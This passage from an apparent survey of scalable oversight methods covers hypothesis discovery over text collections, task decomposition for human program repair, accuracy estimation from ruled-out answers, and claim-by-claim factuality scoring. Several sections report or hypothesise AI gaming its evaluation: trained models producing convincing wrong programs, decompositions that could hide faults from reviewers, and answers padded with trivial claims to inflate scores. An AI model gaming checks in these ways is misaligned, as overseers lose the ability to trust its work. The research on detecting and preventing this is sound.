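Single-text verdicts can support more than a comparison of two averages. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, used them as the building blocks of ordinary statistical models. Each description, such as "is sports-related", becomes a feature φ that is 1 for texts it fits and 0 for the rest. A set of K descriptions and weights w then makes some texts in the collection more probable than others:

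p(x) ∝ exp(w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_Kφ_K(x))

A large positive weight on "is sports-related" favours texts about sport, and a negative weight on "is in English" favours texts in other languages. The method can model trends by letting the weights change gradually over time, and it can cluster texts by assigning each one to a single description. It can therefore find some patterns that depend on many texts, although the validator still reads only one text at a time.

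Good descriptions are hard to find because a computer cannot adjust a sentence in small steps as it can a number. The algorithm first represents the texts numerically and finds a direction in that representation that fits the data well. A language model then writes candidate descriptions based on texts ranked along that direction. The algorithm repeatedly replaces the least useful description with a better one.

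On five collections with known topics, the resulting clusters had an average F1 score of 0.64, compared with 0.27 for simply asking a model to suggest topics. F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing texts and wrongly included ones. In tests with artificial trends, the score fell from 0.64 to 0.47 when the researchers shuffled the texts, so the method was using their order. The method was slow because a model had to judge every text against every candidate. Some of the descriptions were also redundant.

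VisDiff applies the simpler comparison to images. One model captions 20 images from each set, GPT-4 proposes differences from the captions, and a third model, CLIP, scores how well each proposal fits every image. On the hardest 50 of 187 test pairs, such as people practising yoga and people meditating in the mountains, its first answer was right 61% of the time, and one of its first five was right 80% of the time. When the researchers swapped 30% of the images between the sets, the first answer was still right about half the time. With an even mixture, which leaves no difference to find, accuracy fell to almost zero. *RadDiff* (2026) uses the same two steps, proposing differences and then scoring them, to compare sets of radiology images.

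### Finding the pattern before putting it into words

D5's proposer can suggest only differences that it notices in a few texts, so it may miss a rare one. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, reverse the order. Their system, HypotheSAEs, searches the whole training set for numerical patterns and asks a language model to describe only the useful ones. It works in three steps:

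1. A standard tool turns each text into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these numbers from a few active features out of roughly 1,000. Many of the features turn out to correspond to recognisable concepts.
2. A regression selects the features that best predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines got more clicks.
3. GPT-4o reads texts in which a selected feature is strongly or weakly active and describes the difference. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, checks several descriptions on 200 other texts, and the system keeps the most accurate.

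GPT-4o-mini then judged new texts to test the descriptions. Movva and colleagues generated 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets and applied a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025 (0.05/20). They tested each dataset's 20 hypotheses in one regression, so a hypothesis that paraphrased another would add little and tend to fail. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 passed, compared with 24 for the statistical models described above and fewer for two other methods. On speeches from the US Congress, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while the statistical models took 15 hours and cost about $70 on far fewer speeches.

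The description of a feature may not match the feature exactly. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this matters. Suppose that the outcome lies between 0 and 1, and call the difference in its average between texts with and without a property that property's *separation*. Replacing the feature with its description changes the separation by at most

(1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower share of texts without the feature or without the described concept)

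Here *precision* is the share of concept-containing texts that activate the feature, and *recall* is the share of feature-activating texts that contain the concept. If both are 0.9 and each property occurs in 10% of texts, the limit is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Most of the significant headline hypotheses had separations between 0.09 and 0.16 in size, so a guarantee this loose would ensure little or no separation for them, which is why the tests on new texts matter.

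Those tests still rely on GPT-4o-mini. If the model applies the description "being surprised or shocked" more readily to headlines that attract clicks, the hypothesis can pass because of that bias. The headline data do help establish causes, because the website Upworthy randomly showed visitors one of two headlines for the same article, so a difference in clicks comes from the headline. But the described property may not be the cause, since the two headlines usually differ in other ways too.

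A high prediction score can also be misleading. On restaurant reviews, an older method predicted ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs. But the older method's best hypotheses included "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates a low rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends that researchers who generate very many hypotheses use statistical tests designed for that many. This matters more as hypotheses become easier to generate. With 1,000 hypotheses, the Bonferroni threshold falls to 0.00005, and small but real differences need much larger samples to pass.

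### Describing how models behave

The two collections can also be outputs from two models, or questions on which one model does better than another. D5 compared two models at judging whether a statement supported or undermined a claim. Among the undermining statements, the ones only GPT-3 got wrong used positive or uplifting language more often than the ones only the other model got wrong. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 may have taken "undermining" to mean negative in tone.

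Zhong and colleagues applied their 2024 method to Chatbot Arena, where Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus had similar overall ratings. They found that users tended to prefer Llama's answers to open-ended questions and Claude's answers to questions that were technical or contained code. The site's maintainers had reached much the same conclusion by hand.

More recent work uses sparse autoencoders for this purpose. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* applies them to collections of model outputs and argues that methods in which a language model does all the reading are hard to scale. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues respond to a series of disappointing results with sparse autoencoders by arguing that these tools may be poor at acting on known concepts but are especially useful for discovering unknown ones. They list auditing and safety among the applications.

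A developer could use such methods to compare a model's answers before and after training. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, this comparison might have shown that the trained model's programs used fewer helper functions. It would have been much less likely to show that more of the model's wrong answers were convincing, because a validator would have had to recognise a convincing wrong answer when it read one.

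### Training the proposer on the validator's scores

Zhong and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the proposer learned from validity scores. Flan-T5 wrote eight hypotheses about how two groups of four texts differed, scored them itself, and then trained on the highest-scoring one. It did this for 30,000 pairs of groups.

On new problems, average validity rose from 0.22 to 0.37 as judged by the model, but only from 0.07 to 0.10 as judged by crowdworkers. The gain measured by crowdworkers was a fifth as large but still statistically significant, so training on the model's own verdicts did produce better hypotheses. Part of the gap could be due to crowdworkers hedging their answers, and the relative gains were closer, at 68% and 43%. The researchers expect better validators to narrow the gap. They trained the model only once, on very small problems, so the experiment does not show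 whether the gap would widen under longer training.

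## Dividing a task among people who can each check a part

People can check a claim about a dataset by judging one text at a time, but only if they know enough to judge each text. Researchers have tried two ways of matching the check to what a person can judge. One is to have a model rewrite its program as named parts that a less skilled programmer can follow. The other is to give specialists a question they cannot answer and ask them whether the answer lies in their own field.

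### Splitting a program so that people can repair it

In the experiment with misled evaluators, wrong programs had fewer helper functions after training, which made their faults harder to see. An earlier paper with the same two lead authors, *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tried the reverse. GPT-4 wrote programs for contest problems and then split each program into functions, with a name and a short description for each sub-task. People then tried to repair the programs.

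The researchers measured how much a split helped by its *assistive value*:

η(A_d) = ∫₀ᵀ eval(A_dᵗ) dt

Here A_d is the split program, A_dᵗ is the version a person has after repairing it for t minutes, and eval is the share of test cases that this version passes. The integral is the area under the curve of quality against time, so it is larger when the repair is better or faster. Suppose T is 30 minutes and a program passes 40% of its tests until a person fixes it completely. If the fix takes 10 minutes, the assistive value is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 24. If it takes 25 minutes, the value is 15.

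To collect examples, the researchers had several language models split the same programs in different ways. Participants repaired the results and explained what had helped or hindered them. The researchers chose five pairs of splits in which one had a much higher assistive value than the other and participants' comments explained why. They put these pairs into GPT-4's prompts, without changing the model's parameters. GPT-4 used the examples to criticise a first split as a participant might, rewrite it, and predict which of several versions people would repair most easily.

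GPT-4 predicted the better of two splits 78.1% of the time with the examples and 66.7% without them. People who compared two splits without repairing either were right 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. Training a model on people's first impressions of its splits would therefore probably not make the splits more useful.

### What the repair trial found

The 30 participants were 11 experts and 19 non-experts. Six of the experts had won medals in national or international programming olympiads. The non-experts could solve medium problems on a practice site but rarely hard ones. The test used 30 problems for which GPT-4 had written an incorrect program. The human study took 177 hours of work.

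| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Programs fully repaired, original version | 30.0% | 56.7% |
| Programs fully repaired, split version | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Gain in speed from the split | 3.3 times | 2.4 times |

The speed figure for non-experts compares how long they took to get programs to pass an average of 68% of their tests. They took 40 minutes with the original programs and 12 minutes with the split ones. Splitting helped little on easy problems and most on problems that had taken non-experts more than 40 minutes.

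Non-experts with the split programs did about as well as experts without them. The non-experts scored 6.6 percentage points higher, but that is a difference of two problems out of 30, too few to show that they were better. Splitting the programs helped experts just as much, so their lead over non-experts was 26.7 points with either version.

The trial measured repair, which is easier than validation in one important way. Every program was wrong to begin with, and participants could submit new versions until one passed all the hidden tests. They never had to decide whether a program was good enough, so the trial did not measure how often people accept a wrong program. Someone working on a problem without reliable tests would have to make that decision.

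Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge whether its own programs were correct. Its accuracy was higher when the programs were split, rising from 10.2% to 42.9% on problems from APPS and from 26.7% to 62.5% on Code-Contests. Splitting made GPT-4 less likely to accept incorrect programs, but its judgments were still poor. Only 18.3% of the original APPS programs and 6.3% of the Code-Contests programs were correct, so rejecting every program would apparently have been more accurate.

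### Why some splits help and others do not

Dividing a task into more parts is not always better. The researchers also tried a fixed rule that turned every condition and loop into its own function. It produced the most functions and the simplest code by a standard measure of complexity, but it did not help people effectively. The more useful splits followed the steps of the solution instead of the code's syntax.

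In one problem, players remove coins from numbered chests, and the program has to find the fewest moves that empty them all. The task is impossible if there is only one chest or an even number. A poor split had separate functions for preparing the list of chests and making a move, but left the test for impossible cases inside the main calculation. A better split gave that test its own function, so a participant could quickly see that the test was right and look for the fault in the main calculation.

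Separating special cases can also reveal that one is missing. A program for a game with piles of stones checked two special cases in a single dense condition. When GPT-4 gave each case a named function, participants soon noticed that there should have been a third.

Another program had to work out whether a set of switches, each controlling several doors, could unlock them all. The useful split had one function that went through the doors in turn and another that handled a single door. This split showed that the program treated each door separately, even though flipping a switch for one door also changes others. Someone who checked only whether each function matched its description could have missed the error, because it was in the plan connecting the functions.

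### Estimating accuracy from ruled-out answers

Splitting a program still requires someone who can understand the parts. Some questions draw on so many fields that nobody can answer them reliably, though specialists can often rule out some answers. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. Machine learning researchers call such a verdict a *complementary label*.

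Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use specialists' yes-or-no verdicts to estimate how often a model is right. Each question has K options, and each option belongs to a different specialist's field. For every question, a computer picks one option at random and asks the matching specialist whether it is the answer. A "yes" reveals the answer, while a "no" rules out that option. Since the pick is random, the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones.

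Let A be the model's accuracy and r the rate at which it chooses the ruled-out option. When the model is right, it cannot have chosen that option. When it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, its choice is one of the K − 1 wrong options and matches the ruled-out one with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore

r = (1 − A) / (K − 1), which gives A = 1 − (K − 1)r

If there are four options and the model chooses the ruled-out one 10% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 0.70. The result is the same whichever wrong options the model tends to choose, because the computer's pick of which option to rule out is unrelated to that tendency.

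This estimate applies to a whole set of questions and is much less informative about any single answer. In the example, 90% of the model's answers avoid the ruled-out option, but only 70% are right, so an answer that passes the check is right about 78% of the time.

### The cost in precision

A "no" carries less information than a full answer, so the estimate varies more from sample to sample. Its variance with n questions is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n, compared with A(1 − A)/n for ordinary labels, which give the right answer. To match the precision of a set of ordinary labels, one needs

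1 + (K − 2)/A

times as many complementary ones. For four options and an accuracy of 0.70, that is about 3.9 times as many. With 300 questions, the standard error is about 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for ordinary labels. For 16 options and an accuracy of 0.20, one would need 71 times as many.

Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on question sets with known answers. The table shows the average of three runs, with the typical standard error of a single run in brackets. Each run used 300 labels, or 120 for GPQA. The combined estimate used the ordinary labels plus K − 1 complementary labels for each one, and gave more weight to the more precise source.

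| Questions | Options | All ordinary labels | Sample of ordinary labels | Same number of complementary labels | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3% (2.4) | 77.0% (8.0) | 78.0% (1.8) |
| MedQA (medicine) | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9% (1.5) | 92.7% (2.7) | 91.9% (1.1) |
| GPQA (science) | 4 | 59.5% | 64.2% (4.4) | 59.2% (9.4) | 65.1% (3.3) |

The complementary estimates were close to the true figures on average but much less precise. On GPQA, the combined estimate was further from the true figure than the complementary one because the small sample of questions with ordinary labels happened to be too easy.

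The researchers also had a model sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, as a stand-in for a task divided among analysts who each know one sector. On the smaller version of the dataset, the complementary estimate was 10.8% with a standard error of 16.5 points, too imprecise to be useful. On a larger version, it was 26.6% with a standard error of 5.9 points. The method works best when there are few options and the model is fairly accurate.

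### What happens when specialists make mistakes

No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the "no" verdicts from the answer keys, so the verdicts contained no mistakes. The formula is sensitive to mistakes, especially with many options. Suppose that a share ε of the "no" verdicts rule out the right answer, and that these mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The expected estimate is then

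A + ε(1 − KA)

If 4% of the specialists' verdicts are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 0.70 has an estimated accuracy of 0.63 when there are four options. With ten options, a model with a true accuracy of 0.90 has an estimate of only 0.58, so a few mistakes by the specialists would make an excellent model look much less accurate than it is.

An error rate of 4% is realistic for people doing a simple task. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *CLImage*, showed crowdworkers a picture and four randomly chosen labels and asked them to pick a label that did not fit. Across four sets of pictures, 2.8% to 5.2% of the labels they picked did fit the picture. Specialists might make fewer errors in their own fields, but their questions would also be harder.

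The crowdworkers also ruled out some labels more often than others. For pictures of vehicles, they tended to rule out animals. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) describes their choices as somewhat more even than those of models doing the same job. But any preference for obviously wrong options makes the model being tested look more accurate than it is. If people always ruled out an absurd option and the model's mistakes were always plausible, the model would never choose a ruled-out option and its estimated accuracy would be 100%. Yin and colleagues propose letting a computer pick the option, which avoids this problem.

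### Selecting models by ruled-out answers

The estimate can also guide a search for better systems. Yin and colleagues used two programs that repeatedly rewrite the steps a language model follows to answer a question and keep the versions that score well. They replaced the usual accuracy score with one based on complementary labels. The resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on science, mathematics and medical questions.

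This shows that weak verdicts can guide a search, but the evidence is rough. The researchers tried both the raw rate of avoiding ruled-out options and the corrected estimate, and reported whichever did better. On medical abstracts, one search program reached 67.8% with the corrected score and 61.6% with the raw one. On GPQA, it reached 42.4% with the corrected score and 47.2% with the raw one. The correction only rescales the score, so it cannot change which of two systems ranks higher on the same labels. The differences must come from chance or from how the search programs use the size of a score.

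Chance could easily have affected which version scored highest in the GPQA search, because each version was scored on only 88 questions. With one ruled-out option per question and an accuracy near 47%, the standard error of the corrected estimate would be about 12 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem when they used complementary labels to choose a setting for training image classifiers. The chosen classifiers were up to nearly five percentage points less accurate than those chosen with ordinary labels.

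### Who draws the boundaries

A person who checks one part depends on whoever decided where that part begins and ends. Suppose a program estimates the fuel for a journey. One function returns the distance in miles, and another calculates the fuel from a distance in kilometres. One person checks the first function and finds the distance right, and another checks the second and finds the formula right. But the program will estimate about 38% too little fuel because the two functions use different units, which neither person checked. A model that divides the task itself could create such a mismatch between parts by accident, or because training had rewarded it for splits that pass the checks.

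In the repair trial, GPT-4 both wrote the program and split it into parts. Wen and colleagues rejected any split program whose outputs on the test cases differed from the original's. This ensured that the split program behaved the same on those inputs, but not that the parts' names and descriptions were accurate. If a function is named as though it checks every special case but its code checks only two of three, a reader who trusts the name may skip the code.

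The trial did not reward GPT-4 for hiding faults. If the tests can detect a fault, a split that conceals it slows people down and so has a low assistive value. If developers instead rewarded a model whenever people approved its programs, a split that concealed a fault could receive a higher reward than one that exposed it. The researchers did not test this, and they acknowledge that they also did not test programs chosen for subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

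In partitioned supervision, specialists' fields define the parts, not the model under review, and a computer chooses which specialists to ask. However, reviewers can still miss faults that don't belong to any one field. Yin and colleagues suggest using the method to debug large software systems by asking the engineers in charge of each component to confirm that a bug isn't in theirs. If two components work as designed but rely on incompatible assumptions, every engineer can truthfully say that the bug isn't in their component.

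The formula assumes that exactly one of the four options is right. If all four are wrong, the model's choice matches the ruled-out option a quarter of the time, and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.25 when the true figure is 0. A model that wrote the list of options could cause this error by leaving out the right answer. The experiments did not test this, since every question had a fixed list that included it.

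Other researchers are training models to divide up tasks. *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks* describes a project that rewards a model for producing sub-tasks that a weaker model can do and that combine into a correct whole. It leaves open whether good behaviour on the parts carries over to the whole and whether the model will learn to exploit its reward. In *Steering LLMs to Assist Humans via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a system breaks a vague request for a website into a tree of small decisions for the user. The paper reports a 54% improvement in how well the specification matched what the user wanted, and shows that user feedback alone can train the system. Training on user feedback could also teach a model to ask about the choices users enjoy making and settle the awkward ones itself.

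Having someone other than the proposer divide the task would remove some of this risk, but even an honest division can leave a fault between the parts. The fuel program also needs a check of how its functions work together, such as comparing the units one function returns with those the next expects, or running the whole program on a journey whose fuel use is already known.

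## Checking long answers claim by claim

Long factual answers are easier to divide than programs because many of their statements are true or false on their own. The usual method is to split an answer into short claims, check each one against a source, and report the share of claims that the source supports.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced this measure for biographies written by language models. ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 pieces of information per sentence on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones, so a verdict on each whole sentence would have been too coarse. The score of an answer y is

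f(y) = claims in y that the source supports / all claims in y

A model's FActScore is its average score over the questions it answered. The measure assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they meet these assumptions reasonably well.

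### From a paragraph to a score

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband. Eight years later she won another, in medicine." A second model splits this into six claims and rewrites each one so that it can be understood on its own.

| Claim in the answer | Claim rewritten to stand alone | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| born in Warsaw | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | yes |
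| born in 1867 | Marie Curie was born in 1867. | yes |
| she won the 1903 prize | Marie Curie won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. | yes |
| she shared it with her husband | Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband. | yes |
| eight years later she won another | Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1911. | yes |
| it was in medicine | Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize was in medicine. | no (chemistry) |

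The score is 5/6, or 83%. The rewriting matters because nobody could look up "eight years later she won another" without the sentence before it. A rewriting mistake, such as writing 1912, would make a correct claim fail the check.

SAFE, a method that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, made the rewriting a separate step and extended the approach beyond biographies. It also removes claims that are irrelevant to the question, and it checks the rest against web search results instead of Wikipedia. Because a model can raise its precision by saying less, SAFE also sets a target number of facts, K. With S supported claims out of T in total,

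P = S/T, R = min(1, S/K), F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

P is *precision*, the share of claims that are right. R is a proxy for *recall*, the share of a complete answer's content that the response includes. If K is 10, the Curie answer has a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.5 and an F1@10 of 0.63.

VeriScore, another method from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims and reads the neighbouring sentences as it does so, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), VeriScore's developers argued that SAFE's relevance filter also removed many claims worth checking.

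### How reliable the verdicts are

Min and colleagues first had freelancers check the claims. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the model, and each cost about $4 to check. Two freelancers working on the same biographies agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims. ChatGPT scored 58% overall, with scores falling from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Claims were also less accurate near the end of a biography than near the beginning.

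The researchers then automated the checks by retrieving passages from Wikipedia and asking a model whether each claim was true. The best version came within two percentage points of the human score for each of the three systems studied. But errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so an accurate score can include many wrong verdicts. ChatGPT was better than a smaller model at judging individual claims, yet its overall scores were often less accurate because most of its errors were in the same direction, accepting false claims. A method that ranks models correctly may therefore be poor at identifying which sentences in an answer are wrong.

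VeriScore's errors are mostly rejections of claims it should have accepted. In the paper by Amatya and colleagues, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%, while they agreed with each other on 78%. On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. One likely reason is that it gives a true claim the same label as a false one if its search finds no evidence for the claim.

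The choice of source can matter more than the choice of model. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 percentage points and the ranking of the models changed. The splitting is also inconsistent, with two runs of VeriScore on the same answers producing identical lists of claims less than half the time. Splitting more finely can improve the checks, but *ElementCheck* (2026) notes that the number of items, and so the work of checking them, grows quickly in long answers.

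### Which kinds of help make people more accurate

An automatic checker can assist people instead of replacing them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini models. Their AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained its reasoning, and rated the claims and the sentence. It did this 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

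| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, without help | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people, without help | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with people judging the sentences it was unsure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the checker's search results and quotes | 91.3% |

The AI checker was more accurate than people overall, but not on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower. It was right on 60.5% of those sentences, while the majority answer from people was right on 71.3%. Handing those sentences to people therefore improved overall accuracy. The researchers chose the 0.62 cutoff because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the combined figures are probably slightly too high.

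To find out what the people judging those sentences should see, they next had ten groups, averaging 72 people each, rate low-confidence sentences with different amounts of the checker's output. Only showing the search results and selected quotes, without the checker's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy on the 280 sentences. When the checker's hidden verdict was right, this raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

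People who also saw the reasoning and verdicts did even better when the checker was right, reaching 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, so overall they gained little. Showing the verdict and a confidence score without evidence also caused this over-reliance. Neither search results without selected quotes nor a pair of opposing arguments made a clear difference. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same risk, that people "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI.

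These results fit the confirmation-bias explanation that Recchia and colleagues proposed, since people who see only quotes still have to reach a conclusion themselves.

By a later wave, people from the same pool had become more practised, and individuals working without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Quotes no longer improved their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and showing them the full output with confidence scores reduced it. Practice may also explain part of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the people who saw quotes took part after the comparison group.

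Even in the best combination, people judged only about 15% of the sentences. The published accuracies imply that about three-quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences where the AI checker was confident, which no person reviewed. Training a model against this arrangement would most reward mistakes that the checker confidently accepts.

### Padding an answer with easy claims

A model can raise its score by choosing claims that are easy to get right, even when the verdicts are accurate. Suppose the Curie answer also stated that Marie Curie was a person, existed, breathed and was famous. Nine of its ten claims would be right, so precision would rise from 83% to 90%. F1@10 would rise more, from 0.63 to 0.90, because the padding also counts towards the target number of facts. So although the target discourages short answers, it also increases the reward for padding.

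Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Core* by training models to write biographies full of trivial or repeated claims. They also built a fix called CORE, which selects the claims worth checking after the answer is split. The table shows scores with and without CORE. Mistral is a small language model from 2023, and GPT-2 is a much weaker one from 2019.

| Biographies by | FActScore | FActScore with CORE | SAFE | SAFE with CORE |
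|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral, trained to write trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral, trained to repeat claims | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, trained to write trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |

Padding can also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but they never scored higher when CORE was used.

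CORE starts from a list of claims that are almost certain for any answer of that kind, such as "this person exists". It gives each claim c in the answer a weight based on how surprising it is to someone who knows only those:

w(c) = −log P(c | trivial claims)

With base-2 logarithms, a claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of about 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 4.3. CORE then chooses the claims with the highest total weight, provided that no chosen claim implies another. It also requires most of the chosen claims to follow from their original sentences, in case the splitting introduced errors. The final score is the share of chosen claims that the source supports.

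CORE would drop the four trivial claims from the padded Curie answer. It would also drop the claim that she won the 1903 prize, because she could not have shared it without winning it. That leaves four correct claims out of five, or 80%. The weights also discourage listing every possibility when the answer is uncertain. If an answer includes the claims that a coin landed heads, that it landed tails, and that it landed both, CORE keeps only the impossible combined claim, and the score is 0 instead of about 50%.

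CORE lowered the scores of ordinary answers too, by 12 percentage points on medical questions, so scores with and without it are not comparable. The padded texts came from models trained to imitate examples of padding. Nobody trained a model to score highly with CORE in place, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not prevent every way of gaming the score.

### What happens in training

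Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a model on claim-level scores. They first had to speed up VeriScore, which produces the scores, from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds. When they rewarded precision alone, the model wrote much shorter answers, since it is easier to get one fact right than fifty.

Rewarding detail as well created another problem. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment answered that he was an immigration attorney, offered information on immigration law instead, and followed this with many correct facts about it. Those facts were neither trivial nor repetitive, so removing uninformative claims would not have helped. The researchers settled on a reward with three parts:

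reward = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The first part rewards precision, and the second rewards detail, with each additional fact adding less. The third uses a language model to compare whole answers. λ and μ set the weights of the second and third parts. Across six sets of questions, training raised precision by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and answers contained 23% more correct claims. The judge chose the trained model's answers over the original model's more than half the time.

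Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce these gains, though they used only about a tenth of the published training. They also trained one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with each of five methods for improving factual accuracy, and none produced a substantial improvement. The method with the highest precision on biographies achieved it because the model wrote only a single short sentence per answer, with an average of 0.4 supported claims.

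For each method that produced long answers, 178 to 223 of 490 biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on more general requests. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the reward used by Chen and colleagues rises with the number of such claims. But precision fell about as much (7 and 13 points) for the model without any of this training. The score therefore rewards irrelevant claims, but these results don't show that training taught the models to write them. The measured drops may also be too large, because the filter was right about only 55% of the claims it removed.

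*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalizes long or redundant answers and uses a checklist of facts prepared before training. A checklist makes padding less useful, but the model gets no credit for an important fact missing from the list.

### True claims that mislead

An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the line of succession but not how she returned to it and became queen. The biography has high precision despite this omission. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) describes a related fault, in which an answer presents only one side of a disagreement between sources.

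To score omissions, a validator needs a list of what the answer should have contained. *Beyond Precision* (2026) takes the list from external sources and gives more weight to relevant and prominent facts. Suppose a source states that a painkiller relieves headaches, works within an hour, is cheap, needs no prescription, and damages the liver at twice the usual dose. An answer that leaves out only the last fact has a precision of 100% and an unweighted recall of 80%. If the liver warning has a weight of 6 and each of the other facts has a weight of 1, recall falls to 40%. Choosing the weights requires a judgment about what the whole answer is for. *LongRecall* (2025) treats completeness as an unsolved problem for fully open-ended questions.

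True claims can mislead if they are in the wrong order, even when none are missing. In an example from Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Mike turns violent, Amy breaks up with him, and she later goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence. The researchers used a language model to rearrange the events in 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, then tested whether automatic checkers could tell the accurate versions from the misleading ones.

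The measure was the chance that a checker would score a random accurate summary above a random misleading one, so guessing gives 50%. FActScore reached 50.5% using GPT-4o mini. The same model reached 64.2% when it judged whole summaries, so splitting them removed the information it needed.

Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions and adds a check on the order of events:

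score = α × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions supported)

Here α is the share of claims that are events, and the order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Suppose a summary has four events and one description, all true, so α is 0.8. If three of the six event pairs are reversed, the order score is 0.5. The total is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, whereas FActScore would be 1. DoveScore reached 65.3% on the test, much better than FActScore but only about one point above GPT-4o mini reading the whole text. On the most subtle rearrangements, another model that read whole summaries did slightly better than DoveScore.

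### What a share of supported claims measures

These failures come from the combination rule. The share of supported claims depends only on how many claims there are and how many pass, so reordering the claims doesn't change it. Dropping the false claim from the original Curie answer would raise its score from 83% to 100%, even though the answer would cover less and still omit her work on radioactivity. One false claim among 40 gives a score of 97.5%, whether that claim is about a middle name or a fatal dose.

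Requiring every claim to pass would prevent padding from hiding an error, but long answers would often fail because of the validator's own mistakes. If the validator wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, an entirely correct answer with 40 claims would pass only about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). This rule also wouldn't detect omissions or a misleading order. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) attributes the problem to representing an answer as a flat list of independent true-or-false checks, and proposes a structured set of criteria instead.

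The share of supported claims therefore measures precision, and is little help in judging whether an answer is complete or fair. To judge that, someone has to consider the whole answer, which splitting it into claims was meant to avoid. Chen and colleagues brought back part of that task when they included in their reward a judge that compares whole answers.

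## Splitting a long grading rubric among several model judges

Unlike a share of supported claims, a *rubric* can cover completeness and reasoning, because its author decides in advance what a good answer needs and lists each requirement as a separate criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give an example about a patient with severely acidic blood. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The criteria include applying the right formula, recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and explaining why doctors should correct only part of the imbalance at first. The score is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

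score = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

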